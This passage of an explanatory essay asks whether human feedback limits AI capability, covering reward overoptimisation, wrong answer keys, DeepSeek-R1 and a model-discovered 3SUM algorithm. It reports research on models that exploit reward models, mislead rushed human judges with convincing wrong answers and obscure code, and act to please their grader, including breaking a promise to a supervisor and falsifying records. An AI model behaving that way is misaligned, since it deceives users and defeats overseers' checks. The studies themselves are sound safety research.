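
| Weight of the penalty for drifting (β) | Good answer | Convincing wrong answer | Average score from raters | Average true value |
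|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 0.01% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 28% | 0.15% | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 1.1% | 1.50 | 1.46 |
| 0.25 | 90% | 10% | 2.09 | 1.69 |
| 0.125 | 14% | 86% | 2.86 | −0.57 |

At first, training helps, because the good answer starts out 500 times as common as the wrong one. As the penalty weakens, the wrong answer becomes more common than the good one. The raters' score improves in every row, so a developer who watched only that score would see no reason to stop.

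### The overoptimisation curve

Measuring this in a real model takes a very large number of human judgments. To avoid that expense, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised a chat model's answers against the smaller models' scores and rated the results with the gold model.

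They did this in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with no penalty for drifting. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the chat model writes $n$ answers and the reward model picks its favourite. Either way, the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept climbing. These formulas fitted the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

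Here $d$ is the distance from the starting model, measured as the square root of the KL divergence. For each method, $a$ reflects how fast quality improves early on, and $b$ reflects how fast the reward model's errors reduce that improvement. With best-of-n sampling, quality peaks at a distance of $a/(2b)$ and falls back to its starting level at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at $e^{a/b-1}$ and falls back to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

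With larger reward models, training could go further before the answers got worse. As reward models grew from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, $a$ barely changed in reinforcement learning, but $b$ fell steadily. Small reductions in $b$ matter a lot because it appears in an exponent. If $a$ is 1, for example, cutting $b$ from 1/2 to 1/3 moves the peak from a distance of 2.7 to 7.4 and raises its height from 1.4 to 2.5. More comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than guessing.

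Surprisingly, a more capable chat model didn't exploit the reward model faster. A model with 6 billion parameters started better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training, but its quality peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point. The comparison covers only two sizes, and Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may not hold for future systems that can deliberately manipulate a reward model.

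For quality to fall, the reward model must make systematic errors on answers unlike those it learned from. Ordinary noise can't explain the fall. If the errors were independent and normally distributed, with the same spread as the true quality, quality would still rise, though half as fast as the score. Gao and colleagues give length as an example of a systematic error. If the longer answers in the comparisons were always better, the reward model may learn that longer is better without limit. A six-year-old who asks about the moon landing could then get 2,000 words, although no rater ever preferred such an answer.

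In these experiments, penalizing drift had the same effect as stopping early and did not improve quality at any given distance. Fresh feedback should help more than a penalty. Gao and colleagues calculate that training a new reward model on new comparisons at each of $k$ stages would add $b\,d\log k$ to the final quality, if $a$ and $b$ stay the same throughout.

They couldn't find an equally neat rule for the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one:

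$$\text{gain} \;\propto\; \sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

Here $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Setting $K$ much higher than $\log M$ therefore risks overoptimisation, while setting it much lower wastes some of the raters' feedback. Extra feedback brings small returns, since going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the possible gain by only about 22%. In tests with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, the rule accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. The proof makes the strong assumption that each answer's quality is independent of every other's, so comparing two answers gives no information about a third.

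According to Aouad and colleagues, other researchers have found the same rise and fall in methods that use no separate reward model, such as DPO. Combining several reward models, or lowering the scores of answers whose quality is uncertain, can reduce the damage.

### Convincing people who are short of time

Gao and colleagues treated their gold model's scores as correct, so their curves show only the effect of a reward model copying its judge imperfectly. The judge's own mistakes add to that error. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model with human feedback makes people more likely to accept its wrong answers.

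In one task, on reading comprehension, the model read a question about a long passage, chose one of two answers and argued for it. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, then had three minutes with the passage to decide which answer was right. In the other, on programming, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run their own tests on it. They earned more for correct verdicts.

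| Task and source of the training reward | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | Wrong answers accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, with a reward model built from ratings of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, with a reward model built from general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, with a reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People's approval of the answers rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the models were hardly more accurate than before. In the first row's experiment, people misjudged the answers 58.5% of the time after RLHF, which is worse than tossing a coin.

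Before RLHF, the reading model's errors were often easy to spot, for example when it defended one answer and then favoured the other. Afterwards its arguments were consistent, and its invented statistics were more believable. The programs became harder to read and often passed every test that the judges thought of. In one case, the judge accepted a program that passed only 27% of the full set of tests. The judge had rejected the earlier model's program for the same problem, which passed 58%, because its clear layout made the mistake easy to find. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) places such habits in a wider pattern, arguing that training models to maximise reward makes them indifferent to truth, and so prone to empty rhetoric and unverified claims as well as sycophancy.

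In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the code behind these results. The code cut the reading passages so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, and it never gave the reward model the passages. Under these conditions, a model could learn to give convincing answers but not correct ones.

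When Chandna and colleagues restored the passages and used a newer model that reasoned before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they shortened the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text can't fully explain the original result. They tested only the second of the three setups and didn't repeat the study with human judges. In the programming task, the code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs.

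Wen's team replied, in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, that people with little time can't check a long article either, so a reward model that never sees it is realistic. This reasonably defends the reward model, but not a chat model that couldn't read the passage. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about RLHF under good conditions. It is better evidence about judges who can't check an answer and so can reward only how convincing it sounds. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models misled people much less.

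### Behaving as the grader is said to want

A model can also learn how it is graded and act on that knowledge. This is hard to detect because a model that seeks approval behaves the same as one that does what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model acts to please its grader or its developer. They generated two sets of documents, comprising thousands of fictional memos, news articles and papers. In one set, the automated grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other, these preferences are swapped. They trained one copy of a model on each set and compared how the copies behaved. They used training because a capable model might have disbelieved the same claims in a prompt or recognised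 a test.

The models came from early and late stages of the reinforcement learning that produced OpenAI's o3, in a version without safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but it needs the tool to finish its work. The models broke the promise this often:

| Stage of training | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
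|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The grader's supposed wishes had a larger effect on the later model than on the earlier one. When the documents said that the grader valued honesty, the later model kept its promise more often than the earlier one did, so it wasn't simply more dishonest. The effect was also larger in a test that tempted the models to falsify records.

It also happened with choices as trivial as single or double quotation marks in a program. Across 14 coding tests, the later models increasingly followed what the grader supposedly preferred over what users or OpenAI's leadership preferred, or what an invented European law required. When the documents set any two of those other three against each other, the results changed much less. The trend was clear in two of the four main tests and mixed in the other two.

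These results come from a single training run with an automated grader, so they don't show that human ratings have the same effect. They also aren't direct evidence about the o3 that OpenAI released. But working out what the grader prefers should raise a model's score under any grader, human or automated, whose preferences can differ from the developer's. Learning to cheat seems to strengthen a model's tendency to do this. Højmark and colleagues tested an open OpenAI model that other researchers had trained to cheat on programming tests. The grader's supposed preferences shifted its coding style by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. For a similar pair of Kimi models, the shift was only 15 points, compared with 2.

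### When the answer key is wrong

Judges can also reject right answers, and this should happen more often as models overtake the people who grade them. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 of them right, but the researchers at first marked several of those 49 wrong. When the specialists checked those problems again, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and every corrected solution agreed with Astra's.

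Flawed marking is common in physics tests. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review model answers that had been marked wrong. In three tests based on public sources, the physicists found the model at fault in only 4 of 152 cases. One grading program rejected a rope tension of $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ because the answer key wrote the same value as $\sqrt{6}P/18$. On the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard problems, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 47% to 79% after the review.

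The two scores are for different sets of questions, since the reviewers had removed 86 of the 202 as flawed. On these four tests, they also reviewed only questions where the grader had rejected all of the model's attempts, so they couldn't have found questions where the model and the answer key made the same mistake.

These were all examinations, but a developer could easily have used the same questions and answer keys for training. Suppose a key is wrong on 10 questions out of 100. A physicist who answers every question correctly scores 90, while a model that gives the experts' answers, including their errors, scores 100, so the reward favours the less accurate answers. For those ten questions, the ceiling claim describes the training signal exactly, because a model loses marks for answering better than the experts.

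A wrong answer in the key does much more harm if the model sometimes produces the same answer. If the expert made an odd slip that no attempt repeats, every attempt scores zero and the model learns nothing from that question. But suppose the expert forgot a factor of two, and the model makes the same error in 10% of its attempts and gets the rest right. With β at 0.25, the reweighting formula raises the error's share to 86%. The key rewards wrong solutions and gives nothing for correct ones, which combines the two kinds of error that *Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes.

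Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a mathematics model with an answer key made entirely of wrong answers that the same model had given earlier. The model collected 149% more reward on average than it did with a correct key, because it already tended to make those mistakes, but it ended up 8% to 10% less accurate. Zhu and Kang also found that earlier studies, which had reported that wrong keys did little damage, relied on data in which at least 16% of the "wrong" answers were right.

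An answer key of random numbers did even more harm, leaving the model less accurate than it was before training. By the reasoning above, the model should have learned almost nothing from such a key. Perhaps a few of its guesses matched the key by luck, and it learned from those.

Real human errors also made models less accurate. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from a public collection of database queries and corrected 62% of them. Models trained on the original examples were 6% to 12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones. But the harm depends on the number of errors. In the mathematics experiments, an answer key with 10% of its answers wrong reduced accuracy by only about 1.5%, so a few subtle mistakes probably wouldn't do much general damage.

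### The wrong goal

Bad judging clearly limits what a model learns to do, but the ceiling claim is about what it is able to do. The late version of o3 could keep its promise or break it to finish the job, and which it did depended largely on documents about the grader. Similarly, a model trained on the physicists' original key might be able to derive the right answer but give the one that earns marks. Its users would then get the graders' mistakes even though the model could answer better than its graders. A test marked with the same key would give those mistakes full marks, so it wouldn't reveal the model's real ability.

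The ability doesn't always survive intact, though. When Zhu and Kang gave their models several attempts at each problem, the one trained on wrong answers solved fewer problems than its base model. They didn't test whether it had lost the ability to solve the problems it missed or had only become less likely to use it.

If the ability is still there, a little training should bring it back, since 26 bytes were enough to improve a model's arithmetic in Morris and colleagues' experiment. But that training would need a judge who can tell right answers from wrong ones. The specialists could do this for the physics problems only after Astra's answers had led them to recheck their own working.

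## What happens when tests or other models replace human ratings?

Removing human trainers can show what they contribute, and DeepMind did this with the game of Go. Its program AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned to predict moves from records of human games and then improved by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, was given only the rules and began by playing at random. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues reported in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017) that after three days and about 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee.

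AlphaGo Zero also had a better design than AlphaGo, so the score doesn't measure only the effect of human games. For a fairer comparison, the researchers trained a network of the same design to imitate human games. This network predicted human professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of training.

Nobody can repeat the experiment as cleanly with language. Every game of Go has a winner, even if both players move at random, so AlphaGo Zero could learn from its first game. It also faced an opponent of its own strength, which kept its chance of winning near 50%, when a win or loss is most informative. A language model that picked tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would write a particular ten-token answer about once in 10⁵⁰ attempts, so it would practically never earn a reward. Developers therefore still train the model on human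 text first, and remove the human input that usually follows.

### Outcome rewards without demonstrations

The best-known experiment of this kind appears in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek took a base model that had learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, mostly web pages and books, and trained it with outcome rewards alone to produce DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The researchers left out demonstrations because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model tried. Written solutions, for example, often omit the checking and second thoughts that led to them.

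The reward came from fixed rules. A program compared the model's final answer with an answer key or ran its code against tests. The model got a separate reward for marking where its reasoning ended and its answer began. Nobody judged the reasoning. DeepSeek avoided a reward model for these tasks because it had found that a model in long training learns to exploit a reward model's mistakes.

For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, and the training algorithm compared them with one another:

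$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, and $A_i$ sets how strongly training makes that answer more or less likely. If the reward is 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, and four of the 16 answers are right, $A_i$ is +1.73 for each right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. If only one is right, its $A_i$ is +3.87, so a rare success has a larger effect than a common one. If all 16 are wrong, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

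R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school math students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. When the researchers took the most common of 16 answers to each problem, accuracy reached 86.7%, far above the average human competitor's score. The model's answers also grew much longer, and it began to write "wait" partway through an answer and try another approach, although no one had shown it how.

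The model can't have learned much mathematics from the scores. Training ran for 10,400 steps of 512 answers each. If each score carries at most one bit, as Thinking Machines estimates, the scores supplied at most about 670 kilobytes in total, compared with nearly two terabytes from the pretraining text at one bit per token. DeepSeek acknowledges that this text contained a lot of mathematics and code, including many examples of reasoning, and that some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. R1-Zero learned without human ratings or demonstrations, but it started from a model trained on a large amount of human reasoning. DeepSeek also penalized the model for drifting from an earlier version of itself, and replaced that version with the latest one every 400 steps. As the reweighting formula shows, this lets rare habits become common.

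#### Why DeepSeek brought people back

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and often mixed English and Chinese in the same response. The model was also weak at writing and general questions. DeepSeek therefore trained a second model, R1, from the same base. People rewrote some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a natural, conversational style. A language model then used their versions as examples to rewrite thousands more, and people checked the results. DeepSeek trained R1 to imitate this material before giving it any outcome rewards. Further rounds of imitation and reinforcement learning produced the finished model.

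| Test | R1-Zero | R1 after imitation | R1 after outcome rewards | Finished R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 79.8% |
| Chinese mathematics competition (CNMO 2024) | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 78.8% |
| Hard science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.5% |
| Codeforces programming rating | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 2,029 |
| Following exact instructions (IFEval) | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 83.3% |

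The fairest test of the human-style examples is to compare R1-Zero with R1 after outcome rewards, because both had then learned from checked answers. R1 was much better at following instructions and better at programming, but worse on the Chinese competition and the science questions. On AIME, they differed by about one problem out of 30. DeepSeek also found that rewarding the model for keeping to one language made it slightly less accurate. These results give the performance claim some support, since a style that people find easier to read probably made R1 slightly worse on certain hard problems. But the two training runs also differed in other ways, and most users would have been worse off with R1-Zero.

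### Did the training create ability?

DeepSeek presented R1-Zero's new habits as strategies that the model had developed for itself. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, questioned whether training of this kind creates any ability at all. It might only help a model solve reliably what it could already solve now and then. A score from one attempt per problem can't separate these possibilities, so they used pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If the model has a chance $p_i$ of solving problem $i$ on each attempt, and there are $n$ problems, then on average

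$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[1-(1-p_i)^k\big]$$

A test with two problems shows how the measure can reverse a ranking:

| Model | Chance on problem A | Chance on problem B | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 2% | 3.5% | 99.7% |
| After training | 60% | 0% | 30% | 50% |

After training, this model is almost nine times as accurate on a single attempt, but it can no longer solve problem B. This could happen because a model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt fails all 16 attempts 72% of the time. It therefore often learns nothing from problem B, while what it learns from other problems may stop it from producing the rare correct solution.

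Yue and colleagues found this pattern in models with up to 32 billion parameters, in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. On AIME, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model could.

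An AIME answer is a whole number below 1,000, so a model could guess it by luck. To check for this, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the base models solved. They found at least one sound derivation for 24 of 25 school mathematics problems and for five of the six AIME problems they could classify. Training a small model to imitate a stronger reasoning model, unlike training with outcome rewards, raised its score at every number of attempts they tested.

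Even so, pass@k can't establish an absolute limit. Yue and colleagues point out that even random typing would solve every problem given enough attempts. Saying that the base model can solve a problem therefore only means that it can do so within some practical number of attempts.

#### Longer training

Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change the result. Liu and colleagues (2025) reported that prolonged training did enlarge the set of problems a model could solve. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, found little sign of such growth in 20 released models, including ProRL v2, which comes from the same line of work as Liu and colleagues' study.

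Yang divided each model's gain into three parts. "Finishing" is the gain from completing an answer before reaching the token limit, "reliability" is the gain from being right more often once finished, and "reach" is the gain on problems where the starting model finished eight attempts and got all of them wrong. (Yang subtracted the problems that only the starting model solved, because either model can get lucky.) Under tight token limits, finishing made up 82% of the change. Under looser limits, most of the gain was reliability. Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on each of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Of 144 physics problems that only the trained models had solved, 3.5% still counted after Yang sampled more answers or read the solutions.

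Finishing more of its answers may also explain part of R1-Zero's improvement. Its accuracy jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length, about four-fifths of the way through training. However, Yang's models had all learned to reason at length before their outcome training began, mostly by imitating stronger models, so they may have had less left to discover than a base model would.

#### Old skills in new combinations

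A model can also gain a new ability by getting more reliable at steps it can already do some of the time. Suppose a proof takes 30 steps and a base model gets each one right half the time, independently. It would complete the proof about once in a billion attempts, so it would almost certainly fail in a test that allows 1,024 attempts. If training on shorter problems raises its accuracy to 99% per step, it will complete the proof 74% of the time.

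Several experiments suggest that this happens. *Composition-RL* (2026) chained pairs of mathematics problems together, so that the second needed the answer to the first, and tested models on chains of three. A model with 4 billion parameters scored 69% after training on the pairs, compared with 40% after training on the original problems. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the scores were 78% and 58%. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) used a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than they had trained on and could build expressions of a shape they hadn't seen, though they still struggled when most of the calculation fell in the second half of an expression.

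Researchers disagree about whether a model must see examples of combined skills before reinforcement learning can teach it to combine them. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) cites work by Yuan and colleagues (2025) in which reinforcement learning taught a model to combine separate skills in ways it hadn't seen. But in *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that had imitated two-part examples learned to solve problems with three to five parts, while one that had mastered the parts but never seen them combined didn't improve at all. Both results are consistent with how rewards work, since training can strengthen even a small tendency to combine skills, but only if the model sometimes succeeds and is rewarded. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites a supporting proof by Foster and colleagues (2025) that in many cases reinforcement learning needs a base model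 that already covers the desired answers well.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to give models a first success to learn from. They looked for problems that a model couldn't solve in 256 attempts or solved only after dozens. In each of three rounds, they gave the model a teacher's worked solutions to about 20 of these problems, then trained it with reinforcement learning. Across five models, this raised the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary outcome training lowered it by 0.5 points. The teacher's solutions introduced the new methods, and the reward then made the model use them reliably.

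#### A few words in a hundred

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested whether outcome training only makes a model favour answers that were already probable. If so, developers could get the same benefit without training, by using a method that strongly favours the base model's more probable answers. This method helped a little on easier mathematics but brought no consistent gain on AIME.

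They then let the base model write nearly everything and used the trained model's choice only where the two models preferred different next tokens. This affected about 4% of tokens and raised the base model's accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Making the base model start with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, was enough to raise its accuracy to 13.2%. With 256 attempts, the mixture solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%, so accuracy can improve with less loss of variety than ordinary training causes.

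These results fit the reweighting formula, which raises the probability of rewarded answers, whether they were common or rare. Favouring common answers helps only where the common answer is right. Both sides of the dispute can find support in the same model, because the base model wrote 96% of the solution but usually failed without the other 4%.

For small open models, the evidence favours Yue and colleagues' view that ordinary outcome training mostly makes a model more reliable at what it can already do. The experiments on combined skills show that there are exceptions, and no one has published a comparable test of the largest models of 2026. The dispute has limited bearing on the ceiling claim, because a base model's limit isn't a human limit. A model that could do only what its base model can do in a thousand attempts might still do things that no person can.

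### Ratings and tasks made by models

Outcome rewards need a test, and most requests to a chatbot don't have one. For these requests, DeepSeek trained R1 with AI feedback. Its general chat model, DeepSeek-V3, compared pairs of answers to everyday prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model on 66,000 of its choices. V3 wrote its own answer before judging the other two. It judged each pair four times, with the order shuffled because a judge may favour whichever answer comes first. The researchers kept only pairs with a clear winner and made sure the preferred answers were not longer on average than the rejected ones.

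Repeating and shuffling the comparisons reduces random error, and matching lengths removes one known bias. Neither can correct a factual error that V3 makes every time. V3 and R1 came from the same base model, so V3 probably contained few facts that R1 lacked. But its judgments could pass on a standard for what makes an answer helpful, part of which presumably came from people during V3's later training.

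R1's score on a test of everyday requests rose from 76% to 92% in the final stage of training, while its mathematics scores barely changed. But GPT-4 graded the everyday requests, so the result is more direct evidence of agreement between two models' preferences than of what people would think. DeepSeek used the preference reward for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training with it led the model to exploit it.

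Suppose a model attempts 100 problems repeatedly and rates its own work by treating its most common answer to each problem as correct. On 60 of the problems, it gives the right answer in 60% of attempts. On the other 40, it gives the right answer in 20% of attempts and one particular wrong answer in 60%.

| Source of the reward | Average score on one attempt |
|---|---|
| Before training | 44% |
| The model's own most common answer | approaching 60% |
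| A correct answer key | approaching 100% |

The model can gain 16 points with no outside information because training only makes it more consistent in giving the answer it already gives most often. But it then gets the other 40 problems wrong every time, though it used to get them right occasionally. An answer key can identify those 40 problems, which the model's own ratings can't, so training with one can reward the occasional right answers.

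A model's ratings can add more than this when judging is easier than answering, which is probably why the judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment could train a model to be better at mathematics than the judge. But the ratings draw only on what the judge already knows, so a model can't learn from them how an untried experiment would turn out. That requires a result from outside the judge.

#### Tasks without a human author

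Models and programs can also produce the tasks. Each game AlphaGo Zero played was a new problem, and the rules of Go determined the answer. *Composition-RL* does something similar in mathematics by chaining existing problems together. A program can link 1,000 problems with known answers into 999,000 ordered pairs whose answers are also known. DeepSeek similarly used programs to generate logic and arithmetic puzzles for R1.

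Such tasks give a model more practice without more human work, but they have the same limits as the material they come from. A million pairs made from school algebra contain no geometry. One wrong answer among the 1,000 originals would also affect 1,998 of the pairs.

Developers therefore need a way to check the tasks themselves. For R1, DeepSeek collected 7,655 programming problems from two competition websites that don't publish their tests. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote programs to generate new tests. The researchers ran these tests on competitors' submitted solutions, discarding any test that rejected a correct solution and favouring those that caught faulty ones. The model wrote far more tests than people could have, but DeepSeek relied on the competitors' solutions to tell which ones it could trust.

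### A proof that went against expert opinion

In the experiments described so far, someone already knew the answers. A stronger test of the ceiling claim is whether a system trained on human text can establish something nobody knew. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) reports a case in which an Anthropic model did so.

Their October 2026 paper concerns two standard problems in computer science. In 3SUM, a computer receives a list of $n$ numbers and must decide whether any three add up to zero. The textbook method takes about $n^2$ steps, so doubling the length of the list quadruples the work. In all-pairs shortest paths, or APSP, the computer receives a network of $n$ points, such as towns joined by roads of different lengths, and must find the shortest distance between every pair of points. The textbook methods take about $n^3$ steps.

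For decades, researchers had made only slight improvements, which left the exponents at 2 and 3. Many came to assume that no method could lower either exponent by any fixed amount, and they used these two assumptions to argue that dozens of other problems must be hard too. The blog post *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reproduces a note from about two years earlier that calls both assumptions "widely believed". The writer believed them too, but admitted that the many failed attempts weren't mathematical evidence.

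Both assumptions are false. The new algorithms take about $n^{1.9992}$ steps for 3SUM and $n^{2.9995}$ for APSP. They aren't useful in practice, because for a million numbers the lower exponent saves only about 1% of the steps, and the overhead would add far more than that. The result matters because lowering the exponents at all had seemed impossible.

#### How the algorithm works

The central step concerns a network with two large groups of points and one small one. The algorithm is given many pairs, each with one point from each large group, and must decide whether the two points in each pair connect to a common point in the small group. Suppose each large group has $N$ points, the small one has $D$, and there are $N^2/\sqrt{D}$ chosen pairs. Checking them one at a time takes about $N^2\sqrt{D}$ steps. The alternative was to multiply two tables of numbers, which takes slightly more than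 $N^2$ steps but does a lot of unnecessary work, because it answers the question for every possible pair and not just the chosen ones.

The new method starts from a multiplication algorithm that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, which uses an identity found by Arnold Schönhage. The new method carries out only the operations needed for the chosen pairs, which takes about $N^2/D^{0.063}$ steps when the small group is small enough. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities and failed, but Schönhage's happens to have the right structure.

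Researchers had already shown how to convert 3SUM and APSP into questions about such networks. They had built most of these conversions to show that the network problem must be hard. Once that problem had a faster solution, the same conversions produced faster algorithms for 3SUM, APSP and many related problems.

#### How the model found it

An Anthropic employee investigating open problems in the theory of cryptography asked an internal research model to verify and improve some constructions that depend on a related problem being hard. Instead, the model found a faster algorithm for that problem, first for typical cases and then for all cases. The model produced 16 million tokens during the session, with no human input along the way.

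Anthropic then showed the algorithm to Alman and Vassilevska Williams, who simplified and strengthened it, used known methods to make it deterministic, and extended it to other problems. An internal model later checked the main results in Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. In late October 2026, Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* refuted another central assumption in the field, the Exponential Time Hypothesis. An internal Claude model found that proof too, and the proof also has a version in Lean.

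#### What this means for the ceiling claim

A system trained on human text can therefore prove something that no person had proved, so the ceiling claim is false as a general rule. The result also shows that a model need not share its trainers' mistaken beliefs. Its training text must have contained many statements that these problems were probably hard, and very few, if any, that they weren't. A rater in 2025 would have had good reason to prefer an answer repeating the usual view over one promising a faster algorithm, but a proof checker accepts any valid proof, however unlikely the result seemed.

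A more modest version of the claim that human feedback limits models still holds, because Silver and Sutton's argument concerns raters who judge a proposal without seeing the outcome, whereas in mathematics a proof can settle the matter. The algorithm also depended on earlier human work, including Coppersmith's method, Schönhage's identity and the later conversions, so it looks like an extreme case of combining known parts in a new way. Whether the work should count as the model's own is a separate question from whether anyone had done it before.

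The result also doesn't show which part of the training was responsible. Alman and Vassilevska Williams don't describe how Anthropic trained the model, and a leading model of 2026 has typically learned from human text, demonstrations, ratings by people and models, and a great deal of outcome reward. Anthropic's model also had 16 million tokens to try ideas, and a weaker model might have succeeded with more tokens. To find out whether human ratings helped, hindered or made no difference, someone would have to train copies of the same base model with and without them and give each copy the same problem. No one has published such a comparison for a model this capable.

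### What people still supply

Removing human ratings doesn't remove people from the process, as a comparison of these systems shows.

| System | Human examples | Where the tasks came from | What determined success |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | None | Games against itself | The rules of Go |
| R1-Zero | Web pages and books | Mostly collected questions | Answer keys and software tests |
| R1 | The same, plus reasoning that people had rewritten or checked | The same, plus everyday prompts | The same, plus reward models |
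| Anthropic's model in the 3SUM session | Training text that included research papers | A request from an employee | A proof that experts and Lean could check |

People's largest contribution is text, which gives the model its language, most of its knowledge and enough skill to earn a first reward. People also choose the tasks, although a model may solve a different problem from the one it was given, as in the 3SUM session. The choice of tasks affects what a model becomes good at. R1-Zero practised mathematics, programming, science and logic, and remained poor at writing.

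People also have to create the tests, whether by writing an answer key, defining what a program should do or stating a theorem in Lean's language. Lean can guarantee that a proof is valid, but a person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem. When no exact test exists, developers often use rubrics that professionals are now paid to write. A model may do the grading, but the criteria still reflect someone's judgement about what a good answer contains.

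The range of work that machines can check has grown quickly. In 2025 DeepSeek left proofs out of R1's training because it was too hard to tell whether they were correct. By October 2026 Lean could verify a proof at the forefront of mathematics. DeepSeek also did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests took so long to run. Faster or cheaper testing should reduce that problem.

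A program can count the words in an essay and perhaps check its dates, but it has no rule for deciding whether the essay is interesting. It also has no rule for judging advice about a career or a friendship, and even a good outcome may not show whether the advice caused it. For tasks without a reliable reward, DeepSeek had people prepare examples and kept the reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps.

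## Is the intelligence of a human-trained system really that of its trainers?

Anthropic's model found a faster algorithm for 3SUM with no human help during the session, but people had written most of what it learned from. According to the attribution claim, those people deserve the credit. Ada Lovelace published an early version of this claim in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

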